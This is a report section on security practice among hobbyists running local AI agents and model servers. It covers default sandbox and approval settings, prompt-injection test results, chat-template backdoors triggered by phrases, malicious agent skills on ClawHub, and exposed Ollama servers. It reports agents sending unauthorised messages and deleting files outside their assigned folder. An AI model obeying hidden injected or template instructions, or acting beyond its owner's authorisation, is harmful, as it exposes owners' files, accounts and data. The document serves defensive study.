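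### What the software does by default

Default settings are the clearest available evidence of practice. The commercial tools in this table are a comparison.

| Program | Approval of commands | Sandbox for commands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Runs them without asking | Off unless the owner turns it on |
| Hermes Agent | Reviews commands that its rules flag as dangerous | Containers available |
| OpenCode | Ten built-in rules allow, block or ask | None |
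| Claude Code (commercial) | About 150 built-in rules; since August 2026, an automated check on many plans | Off unless the user turns it on |
| Codex (commercial) | About 120 built-in rules | On, but can offer to rerun failed commands outside it |

OpenClaw's maintainers say they chose this default deliberately, for a personal assistant with one trusted owner. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirmed that, by default, the sandbox was still off and commands ran without prompts. Users who want tighter limits can copy a configuration that refuses all shell commands, and a built-in audit lists risky settings.

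The program is much stricter about who may give it orders. If a stranger messages the agent, the program by default sends a code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. This stops the baking club from messaging Ana's agent directly, but it doesn't block the club's email, because Ana asked the agent to read her messages.

Hermes Agent has more safeguards on commands. Nous Research's *Security* lists eight layers of protection, including approval of dangerous commands, restrictions on writing files and container isolation. OpenClaw, a rival project, agrees in a published comparison that Hermes reviews flagged commands, but says it can approve them automatically in some situations where nobody is present. The Hermes developers do not treat these reviews as a firm barrier. Their policy, which OpenClaw quotes, is that only the operating system can contain a hostile model.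 This supports running the agent in a separate account, container or virtual machine, as many forum members recommend.

Nobody can tell from the default settings how many OpenClaw agents are isolated, because an owner who runs the program in a virtual machine may sensibly leave its own sandbox off. The published guides show that some hobbyists use virtual machines, but people who write guides are likely to be more careful than those who don't. A survey of where people run their agents would help more than a count of sandbox settings.

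Sandboxes also interfere with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that they sometimes blocked software tests, builds and access to the graphics card. Some tools offer to rerun each failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn it off altogether. A sandbox also does not protect the files inside it, so an agent with write access to a folder can still wreck its contents. Read-only access prevents this, but it only works for jobs that involve no editing.

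### How carefully people approve commands

The best data on approvals come from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted commercial coding agent, so the rates may differ for hobbyists who run local models.

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or turned them off for shell commands.

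Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study measured. At one point, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

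Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in human approval looking poor. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so people might be more careful at home. The drop in refusals during long sessions is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were the same throughout. It suggests that asking an owner to approve every command is a weak safeguard when an agent runs hundreds of them.

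People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be supervising it. New Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users did so more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. But people seldom watch an assistant that runs overnight.

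Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would prefer a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The most common advice on the OpenClaw forums is similar. Limiting access also suits home users better than an automated check, since restricting a folder doesn't depend on a second model's judgment.

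### What has gone wrong

One OpenClaw owner reported that an agent got stuck overnight, retrying the same task and using about two million tokens in six hours. The agent had permission to work unattended, and nothing limited its retries. Akhond and colleagues quote a reply in the thread that told people to run the program only in a container with read-only permissions, never directly on their own machine. This is good general advice for protecting files, but a container does not limit token use, so the owner needed a cap on retries or tokens.

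A local model would have been clearly cheaper here. One r/LocalLLaMA member reported an electricity cost of about $20 for eight billion tokens. At that rate, the whole loop would have cost around half a cent.

Another owner installed OpenClaw on a PC and connected it to Discord and Telegram. The agent then sent messages on Discord and Instagram that the owner had not authorised. Akhond and colleagues classify this as a failure of access control but did not establish the cause. The owner does not mention connecting Instagram, so the agent may have reached it through a browser that was already logged in. If so, running the agent in a separate computer account without the owner's logins would have prevented the Instagram messages, and requiring the owner's approval before each message would have stopped the Discord ones.

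The maintainers' changes are easier to trace on GitHub, although Akhond and colleagues do not link them to these two incidents. One issue was a complaint that users could not easily see what an agent was about to do. The maintainers added a panel that shows pending actions and requires approval. This helps people who use approvals, but in September agents still ran commands without them by default. Another issue was a report that poor records made prompt injection hard to detect, and the maintainers improved the logs. In response to a third, they separated chat channels more strictly, so information from one is less likely to appear in another.

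Akhond and colleagues examined 180 security issues from the project, of which 137 had been closed, though not necessarily fixed. According to their guide, the maintainers usually take no action on a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a barrier such as a sandbox, an approval or a login. By that standard, the loss of Ana's recipe would not count as a flaw in OpenClaw, because she had given the agent permission to read the file and send email. The rule is consistent with the project's design, but it leaves the owner responsible for a danger that the default settings do little to reduce.

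A hobbyist's test in October 2026 showed what those settings allow. The tester ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with a local four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's audit had flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem before the test began. This account comes from ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), another AI-written summary, which names a different Qwen model when it describes the audit. The main result is still believable because it fits the maintainers' own documentation.

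Automated audits can also overstate risks. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 warnings. The auditing software then classified 615 as probable false alarms, mainly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. It confirmed 31 and left 34 for a person to review. One warning concerned an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to edit its own long-term memory file, which could change its behaviour in later conversations. An owner who saw all 680 warnings at once might well have ignored that one.

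Careful settings cannot protect an owner from every flaw in the program itself. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in which OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking. Isolating OpenClaw would limit the damage from such a flaw, which is a reason to prefer isolation to OpenClaw's own controls.

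In the threads that Akhond and colleagues quote, other members responded with advice, and nobody appears to have faced a penalty for running an agent carelessly, so the main consequence of ignoring the norm is the accident itself.

### Does a local model make an agent safer?

A local model keeps the text an agent works with away from a model provider, which benefits someone whose agent reads medical letters or bank statements. The agent can still send those documents elsewhere, since the email tool in Ana's example works the same way whichever model calls it. OpenClaw also stores conversation records on the owner's disk, where any program with access to the owner's files can read them. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) concludes that privacy depends on disciplined deployment and not on local hosting alone.

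Small models may also be easier to trick. OpenClaw's maintainers advise against using small or old models for any agent that has tools or reads material from strangers. They say small models are usually fine for an assistant that only chats with its owner. For people who must use a small model with tools, the maintainers recommend a sandbox for every session, read-only tools and no web access. The tester with the Mac mini ran a small model with web access and no sandbox.

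Tests only partly support this warning. In an October 2025 test, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) found that models from Qwen and Meta, whose weights are widely available, followed injected instructions more often than models from OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which almost never did. But xAI's models, which most people use through a hosted service, did worst. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 injection attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

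A model can also have a low attack success rate because it is less capable. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work with instructions hidden in the material. In OpenClaw, the attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 65.0% of the time against GPT-5.2, both hosted models. They succeeded 30.9% of the time against gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It did better than GPT-5.2 partly because it could handle less text and missed some of the hidden instructions. A model that misses an attack for that reason may also miss parts of its owner's documents. At 4.89 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b would need about 73 gigabytes of memory, so its score is weak evidence about the much smaller models that fit on a Mac mini.

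In some local set-ups, an attacker could also make part of an email look like an instruction from the owner. A chat template uses special markers to show the model where each speaker's turn begins, and programs that serve local models do not always distinguish a real marker from the same characters typed into a message. Hosted services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's filter these markers out. OpenClaw removes the common ones, including those for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, before outside material reaches the model. A home-made agent without such a filter could still be vulnerable.

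Removing a model's refusals might further weaken its resistance to hidden instructions, but the effect probably depends on the attack. A request to email a recipe is not harmful in itself, so an ordinary model has little reason to refuse it, and an uncensored model may do no worse. The difference could matter more when the hidden text asks for something plainly destructive, such as wiping a disk, which an ordinary model might refuse no matter who seemed to be asking. This is inferred from how refusals work rather than measured.

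The newest hosted models can resist attacks very well. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automated check switched on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with a similar check and 19.03% with full access. These are again commercial tools. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before treating the problem as solved. He doubted, for example, that any such check could catch an apparently routine instruction to install a package that turns out to be malicious.

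Other tests found more failures. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded an average of 19.6% of the time across model families, as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic test. In *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks through a group chat worked on every model tested. This suggests that the problem lies in how agents handle chat messages, which a better model may not fix. The studies used different attacks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

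Even a low success rate for attacks is a problem for an agent that reads everything. If each hostile email had a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 would succeed is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. If each had a 20% chance, ten emails would bring the probability to 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails once against a model may fail every time, but an attacker can easily try different tricks.

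An agent's access therefore matters more than where its model runs. A small model that can read only one folder and has no outgoing connection cannot email anything to a stranger, however easily it is fooled, though it could still damage the folder if it also has write permission. A strong hosted model with access to every account is harder to fool, but one mistake could do far more damage, and its provider receives everything it reads. The offline set-up avoids both dangers by excluding live email and the web, two of the main reasons people want an assistant.

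## Do hobbyists keep their model servers off the open internet?

Most hobbyists probably keep their model servers off the open internet, but largely because the software isn't reachable from the internet by default. Scans still find thousands of servers that take commands from anyone, and nobody knows how many belong to hobbyists. A stranger who finds one can use the owner's models and can often add, copy or delete them too.

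### How a private server becomes public

An engine such as Ollama is a server even on a laptop, because it receives requests from other programs, such as the front end, and returns the model's replies. It listens at a network address and a port, a number that identifies one program on the machine. By default, Ollama uses port 11434 and the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so other computers cannot connect. If the owner changes the address to 0.0.0.0, Ollama accepts connections from every network the computer has joined. It does not require a password in either case.

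People change the setting for ordinary reasons, such as using a phone to chat with a model on a desktop or running the front end on a second computer. At home this usually opens the server only to other devices in the household, since most routers block outside connections. The server becomes public if the owner also sets the router to forward the port, or uses the same setting on a rented machine with a public address. tianpan.co's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Exposed to the Public Internet* lists both mistakes, along with a third that involves containers.

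The container mistake is the hardest to notice. Ollama's example command for Docker, a popular container program, opens the port on all of the computer's addresses. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) warns that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help, because Docker routes traffic around ufw. An owner can therefore run a public server while believing the firewall has closed the port. Adding 127.0.0.1 to the port setting in the Docker command prevents this.

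Sometimes another program exposes the server without the owner changing any setting. In August 2026, researchers disclosed that NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool for running agents, had set Ollama to accept connections on every network address (Digital Matters, *Local AI Agent Security*, 2026). A web page could then use a visitor's browser to send commands to Ollama. An attacker could have used this to plant lasting instructions in the model (The Hacker News, *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw*, 2026).

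In *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, the developer Ganglani (2026) recorded the network traffic of an Ollama set-up to check two viral videos that claimed local AI isn't private. Ganglani found three real ways for data to leak: the lack of a login, the 0.0.0.0 setting, and usage reports sent by the programs people connect to Ollama.

### What the scans found

Three scans give the most detail about exposed Ollama servers. For Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* (September 2025), the company's Talos security team searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, then sent each server a harmless question with a known answer. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026) reports a much longer project with Censys, a company that scans the whole public internet. The security company Rapid7 ran the third scan on 10 November 2026, and Cornelißen describes its results.

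| | Cisco | SentinelOne and Censys | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Published September 2025 | 293 days, from about March to December 2025 | 10 November 2026 |
| Method | Index search, then a test question | Repeated scans of hosts and their model details | One scan of model lists, with no questions sent |
| Ollama hosts | 1,139 | 175,108 | 7,675 |
| On home or consumer networks | – | 56% or 32%, depending on the classification | – |
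| Advertise tool calling | – | 48% | – |
| Signs of removed safeguards | – | At least 201 hosts | – |
| Other findings | 214 had a model ready to answer | 36% of hosts appeared only once | 4,209 had traces of strangers |

The share of hosts in homes is uncertain because an internet address doesn't reliably show what kind of building a host is in. Fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, accounted for 56% of SentinelOne's hosts. In a broader grouping, telecom and residential networks accounted for 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. Small businesses also use home internet providers, and some hobbyists rent cloud machines, so neither figure is a count of hobbyists.

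It's also hard to tell from the models which hosts are home computers. The most common quantisation setting, found on 48% of hosts, suits a home computer, but it was also the most common on cloud machines.

The scan found that 48% of the servers advertised tool calling. Ollama advertises tool calling when a model can write tool calls, and the scan could not detect whether the owner had a harness to run them. The figure therefore shows that tool-capable models are popular, but not how many of the servers worked with an agent. SentinelOne overstates the result when it describes these servers as systems that can execute code and reach other software.

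The 201 hosts with signs of removed safeguards are about 0.1% of the total. SentinelOne found them by looking for standard "uncensored" system prompts and calls the number a lower bound. The true number is probably far higher, because an abliterated model needs no such prompt.

### Why the counts differ so much

SentinelOne's figure of 175,108 exposed servers includes every host that appeared at any time in 293 days. One computer may also count as several hosts, because home internet providers sometimes change their customers' addresses. The number of exposed servers therefore did not jump from 1,139 to 175,108 and then fall to 7,675.

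The project made 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each reachable host once a day, about 25,000 servers were open on a typical day. That assumption is plausible because the most persistent 13% of hosts averaged about 241 observations each. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports a similar number from a separate count and says cloud providers hosted most of the servers. Malware Patrol counted more than 14,000.

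Cisco's number is small partly because its team could find only servers that Shodan had already indexed. The team found the first thousand in ten minutes, and Tailscale, which sells software for private networks, used that fact as the headline of *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). The speed shows how easily an attacker could get a list of exposed servers, but it doesn't measure how common exposure is.

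Some of the hosts are also decoys, often called honeypots, which security researchers set up to look like careless people's servers and record whoever connects. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys, some of which imitated Ollama. They went online in late October 2026, so Rapid7's scan two weeks later may have found them. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that exposure figures should exclude probable decoys.

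Other totals cover much more than Ollama. Censys (2026) reported that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, gives the underlying counts, 164,088 servers in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026. Of the July servers, 113,926 ran n8n, a program for automating office work, and fewer than half as many ran OpenClaw, the second most common program. The overall growth therefore doesn't show that people became more careless with Ollama.

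### How many servers stay closed?

The number of exposed servers can't show how careful people are unless we also know how many people could have exposed one. Suppose all 7,675 public servers belong to people who opened Ollama to their other devices. If 10,000 people have done that, most of them did it unsafely, but if a million have, fewer than one in a hundred did.

Most Ollama servers are almost certainly closed to the internet. The nearest thing to a total comes from Ollama's chief executive, Morgan (2026), who says in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* that about 10 million developers use Ollama each month. The estimate of 25,000 open servers is 0.25% of that, and Rapid7's count is 0.08%. Morgan's figure is for users rather than servers, and he was promoting the company, but even if only a million of those developers ran a server, 25,000 would be 2.5%.

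Closed servers are weak evidence of a norm, because keeping a server closed takes no effort. It would be much more informative to know what share of the people who wanted to reach their model from elsewhere did so privately. The scans can't measure that share because they don't detect properly private servers.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login. This figure has the same problem, because the sample leaves out the owners who did the most to protect their servers.

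### What strangers do with an open server

The usual complaint is that strangers steal computing time, which slows the owner's machine and adds to the electricity bill. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* cites the security company Pillar Security, which says that many criminals already do this. Some resell the access for a fraction of what cloud companies charge, according to tianpan.co. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use an open Ollama server to direct an automated hacking tool, as VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools* reports.

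Most visitors to Lenhard's decoys seem to have only checked what the servers were running. Over four weeks, the 14 servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three-quarters of the requests were queries about which models or software versions a server had, and some of these probably came from researchers running their own scans. Only 5.8% of requests were attempts to use a model, or about 63 a day for each decoy.

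Real servers may be misused more than the decoys were, because anyone who recognised a decoy would have used another server instead. Some visitors asked a riddle about sheep and changed the numbers each time, which would expose a decoy that gives prepared answers.

Rapid7 found traces of strangers on 54.8% of the open servers it scanned. Most were entries in the list of installed models that the owner was unlikely to have made, such as markers containing the server's own address. On 55 servers, the entries pointed to password files and other sensitive locations, but Rapid7 could not tell whether anyone had read them. Some markers from June were still there in November, so unless those servers were decoys, their owners had gone five months without noticing or removing the markers.

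An open server can also cost its owner money. About 79% of the open servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs on Ollama's paid cloud service. If the owner has logged in to that service, a stranger could use the account without breaking into anything. Rapid7 found no proven case of this, and listing a cloud model does not show that the owner had logged in.

Strangers can alter models too. Lenhard recorded attempts to replace a server's model with another, and points out that whoever controls the replies could change the tool calls in them. Altered tool calls are the most serious risk for someone whose agent uses the server, because their own harness would run the attacker's commands.

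### Who should add the lock?

Security advice on remote access is consistent, and it agrees with what members of the OpenClaw forums tell one another. Cornelißen and *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of internet-connected devices, both recommend leaving the server on its local address where possible. Someone who needs remote access should use one of two arrangements:

- A private network, or VPN, connects the owner's phone and computers to one another wherever they are. Other people's devices cannot reach the server.
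- A reverse proxy is a program that receives every request first and passes it on only if the sender has logged in. Security Boulevard (2026) recommends this for Ollama, which has no login of its own.

Cisco also suggests changing the port number and hiding the program's name. This would keep a server out of some scans, but anyone who found it could still use it.

A private network is the better choice for most hobbyists, because a mistake in setting it up usually locks the owner out, while a mistake with a reverse proxy can leave the server open. Ollama's documentation includes an example for nginx, a common proxy program, but Cornelißen points out that the example only forwards requests and that users have to add the login themselves. Ollama's examples for two services that give a home server a public address also leave out the login, so a hobbyist could follow the official instructions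 exactly and still publish a server without a password.

The strongest argument for building a login into Ollama is that the people most likely to need one don't know they have to add it. But a compulsory password would be a nuisance for the majority who never open their server, and every front end would have to store it. Ollama could avoid most of these problems by requiring a password only when the owner changes the server's address from 127.0.0.1.

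Other hobbyist programs already offer more protection. The llama.cpp server and LM Studio, another popular engine, also accept requests only from their own machine by default, and both let the owner turn on a key requirement. SillyTavern goes further by rejecting any device whose address is not on an approved list, even when its owner opens it to the network. The owner can turn the list off.

Cisco partly blames default configurations for exposed servers, but cbuctok (2025) replies in *Your LLM Servers Are Exposed* that Ollama's default is safe. Both have a point, since the default address is safe but nothing protects a person who changes it.

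Nobody enforces the advice on home users. A cloud company can disconnect a customer's open server, but SentinelOne notes that home networks often have no equivalent. Forum members can't see one another's settings, so they learn about an open server only if its owner mentions it.

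## What do people check before running a shared model, character or plug-in?

Most hobbyists seem to judge a shared file by who uploaded it and how many people have downloaded it, and few appear to look inside. Not looking inside has become less dangerous for model weights, because the formats that most people now download were designed not to run code. It is still dangerous for agent add-ons, which often contain programs. In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious add-ons to one marketplace and faked their popularity.

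### What each kind of file can do

A malicious file can run code or add instructions that the model then follows. The code usually runs with the user's own privileges, so it can read documents and saved passwords. The instructions can only make a model without tools write misleading text, but an agent may act on them.

| Shared item | What it contains | Can it run code? | Can it steer the model? |
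|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Parameters saved in Python's own format | Yes, as it loads | Yes, if someone altered the weights |
| Safetensors weights | Parameters stored as plain numbers | Not by design | Yes, if someone altered the weights |
| GGUF file | Quantised weights, settings and usually a chat template | Not by design, though a template can if the engine handles it carelessly | Yes |
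| Character card or preset | A persona, or saved prompts and sampling settings | Not normally | Yes |
| Front-end extension | A program that adds features | Yes | Yes |
| Agent skill | Instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts | Yes, through its scripts or the agent's own tools | Yes |
| Tool-server settings | Details for starting or reaching a program that gives an agent more tools | Yes, if they name a program to start | Yes, through the tools' descriptions |
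| Container file | A recipe for downloading and running programs | Yes, and it can reach the owner's files if it shares too many folders | Indirectly |

A character card is among the safer things to share, because it only adds text to the prompt. A malicious card could make a character recommend a product or keep offering a link, but users can usually find such an instruction by reading the card in an editor. If the front end lets the model use tools, the card's text can also influence how the model uses them.

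Tool-server settings and container files are often short enough to read. The important lines name a program to run, a folder to share or a port to open. An extension may have thousands of lines, so most users have to trust its author.

### From pickle to safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any Python function, including one that runs a system command. Loading a malicious pickle model can therefore run an attacker's program before the user types anything. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. Model makers took on the risk because PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, saves its files with pickle.

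*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an earlier search that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Other malicious files have stolen passwords or given attackers remote control of the user's computer.

Hugging Face released safetensors as a replacement in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and the format has no place for a command.

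Hugging Face, the AI company Stability AI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, then commissioned an outside audit. Two consultants from Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, spent five days on it in March 2023. They found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. They did find an imprecise specification and missing checks that let one file pass as two different formats, and the developers fixed both. The audit was short, but the format is deliberately simple.

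After the audit, Hugging Face began installing safetensors automatically with Transformers, its library for loading models, and planned to make it the default format for saving models. By April 2026, safetensors was the default format for distributing models on its site, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The company handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, so no single company now owns it.

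Pickle has become much less common among new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Only the first figure includes older repositories, so the difference does not mean that most old pickle files have gone.

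The rise of safetensors is harder to measure because the published figures cannot all describe the same thing. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) gives a total of more than 700,000 models using the format, which would be about 39% of the 1.8 million that Kellas and colleagues say Hugging Face hosted that year. But the study of model hosting cites an adoption rate of 6.6%, and Hugging Face wrote of "tens of thousands of models" in 2026.

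GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of quantised models on Hugging Face in April 2026, so a hobbyist who only chats with quantised models will rarely come across a pickle file. Someone who also runs speech or image-recognition software is more likely to find one, because several popular libraries for those tasks still use pickle.

### Defaults did more than pressure

Default settings probably explain most of the move away from pickle. Current tools can save a model as safetensors without its maker choosing that format, and Transformers loads the safetensors copy first when a repository contains both. The new defaults don't convert old files, which fits with there being little pickle in new repositories and a lot in older ones.

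Convenience also drew hobbyists away from pickle, and many would have stopped using it even if they had never heard that it was dangerous. EleutherAI reported that safetensors files load about 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, and programs can read just the part they need. Hobbyists adopted GGUF partly because it needs only one file.

There is less evidence that community pressure mattered. The audit and the new defaults came from organisations, and EleutherAI wrote at the time that the danger was not widely known among people who work with machine learning.

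In one documented case, users whose models had stopped working pressured some library maintainers into switching off a PyTorch safety feature. The feature is a restricted loader that rejects unexpected functions in pickle files, and PyTorch's developers made it the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader rejected. Safetensors spread more easily because it was faster as well as safer, so most people gave up nothing by adopting it.

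Checking that a file is in a safe format does not protect against flaws in the program that reads it, but updating the program protects against known ones. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-44513* describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library for image models, that could run code from a stranger's repository even when the user had forbidden it. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* reports that a malicious file could corrupt memory through PyTorch's restricted loader. *Bleeding Llama* reports that Ollama had a flaw that could leak the contents of its memory, which its developers fixed in version 0.17.1.

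### How a chat template can carry hidden instructions

A chat template can contain conditions, for example to add extra text when a model needs it to call tools. Conditions also let someone add instructions that appear only in certain conversations.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested this attack. The attacker downloads an honest GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to its template, leaves the weights alone and uploads the result. Each time the user sends a message, the altered template looks in it for a trigger phrase. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the honest template produces from a conversation *m*, the altered template produces:

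- *T*(*m*), if the latest message does not contain the trigger
- the hidden instructions followed by *T*(*m*), if it does

Suppose Ana, from the carrot cake example, downloads such a model. She asks it about baking and adds "include references if relevant", one of the triggers in the experiment. The template inserts an instruction to recommend a particular website above any system prompt she has written. She sees a helpful answer with a link, but not the instruction. If she leaves out the phrase, the model behaves normally, so a few test questions would probably not reveal the problem.

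The researchers tried the attack on 18 models. When the trigger was present and the hidden text was an instruction to give wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell only from 90.0% to 67.6%. Models that follow instructions well tended to be more vulnerable, because the hidden text sits where their owner's instructions normally go.

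The attack also worked on agents. In one set of tests, it redirected gpt-oss-20b in 69% of cases and a small Qwen model in 19%. A standard defence against prompt injection made no measurable difference in these tests, because it marks off text that arrives from tools, while the template inserts its instructions directly into the prompt.

Some templates can also run code if the engine processes them outside a sandbox, as Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101* explains. A popular Python version of llama.cpp had this flaw in 2024, and infosecge's *The First Practical Malicious-Model-File RCE Is Here, and It's a Jinja2 Template* reports another case in SGLang, an engine used mostly on servers. A sandbox stops the code but not hidden instructions, which are ordinary text.

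### Who should check the template?

Hugging Face and LM Studio both declined to treat hidden instructions as a flaw in their products. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes their replies to Pillar Security, which reported the problem. In June 2025, Hugging Face decided that the problem concerned how its website displays templates, and promised only to consider it in future designs. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for reviewing models and downloading trusted ones. Neither company had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their later paper.

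LM Studio's answer would be more reasonable if users could easily see what they were meant to review. According to Fogel, LM Studio's model search did not show templates, and the program loaded them automatically. Hugging Face's website showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. An attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the popular 4-bit version, so a user who read the template on the website could still download the poisoned file.

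Hugging Face's automatic scans also raised no warning when Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, which they later removed. The scans check for malware and unsafe code, and a template with hidden instructions contains neither.

It is unclear how often attackers use this method. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson collected data on about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting. None was malicious, and most of the differences came from people adapting models to particular programs.

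That result is reassuring, but the search may have missed many files. Hodgkinson counted about 219,000 files, or 1.4 per model. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April, or ten per repository. If both counted files the same way, Hodgkinson's search missed most of them, possibly including the later files in a repository, where Fogel warned that an attacker could hide a poisoned template.

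A small project called *Canary* reports 24 malicious templates among more than 130,000, or about one in 5,400. Twenty were written to run code and four to steer the model. One told the model to insert a link and conceal the reason, but it may have been a researcher's experiment, since its repository had "test" in its name. *Canary* claims no false positives, but also calls its findings "review prompts, not verdicts". Tampered templates also featured in Faisal's report, mentioned earlier, on the five malicious models that Hugging Face disabled in November 2026.

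Probably few hobbyists read templates, though nobody seems to have surveyed them. Pillar Security says that anyone can read a template but that people don't treat it as something that affects security. The company sells a product that checks templates, so it benefits from concern about them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) independently found limited awareness of loading risks among practitioners and developers.

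Fogel and colleagues published a free tool that shows every difference between the templates in two GGUF files. It is most useful when the original developer has released its own GGUF file. People often change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. For many ordinary models, a hobbyist can avoid the problem by using the engine's built-in template instead of the file's. Models that call tools often need their own templates, and hidden instructions matter most in those models.

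### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill teaches an agent to do a particular job, such as checking share prices. It needs only an instruction file called SKILL.md, though it may include scripts. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) points out that a skill can both supply programs and change how the agent behaves. OpenClaw users share skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace where, in early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

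*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that a fake Yahoo Finance skill included instructions for users to download and run a program before asking for financial data. The program was malware with a name similar to OpenClaw's, and the skill had no financial features. The attack relied on the agent to pass the instructions to its owner, who was more likely to trust them because they came from the agent.

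The security company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and on 1 February disclosed a large campaign, later known as ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* compares Koi's results with those of Bitdefender, another security company. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds a count by the security group Antiy CERT. Two further studies used stricter tests. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed each case by hand, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour.

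| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious skills | What the count means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (12%) | First audit |
| Bitdefender | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | More than 824 (about 8%) | Wider scan |
| Antiy CERT | Total not given | At least 1,184 | Skills traced to 12 accounts |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | An archived copy of ClawHub | 76 | Scanner alerts that a person checked; many others remained unchecked |
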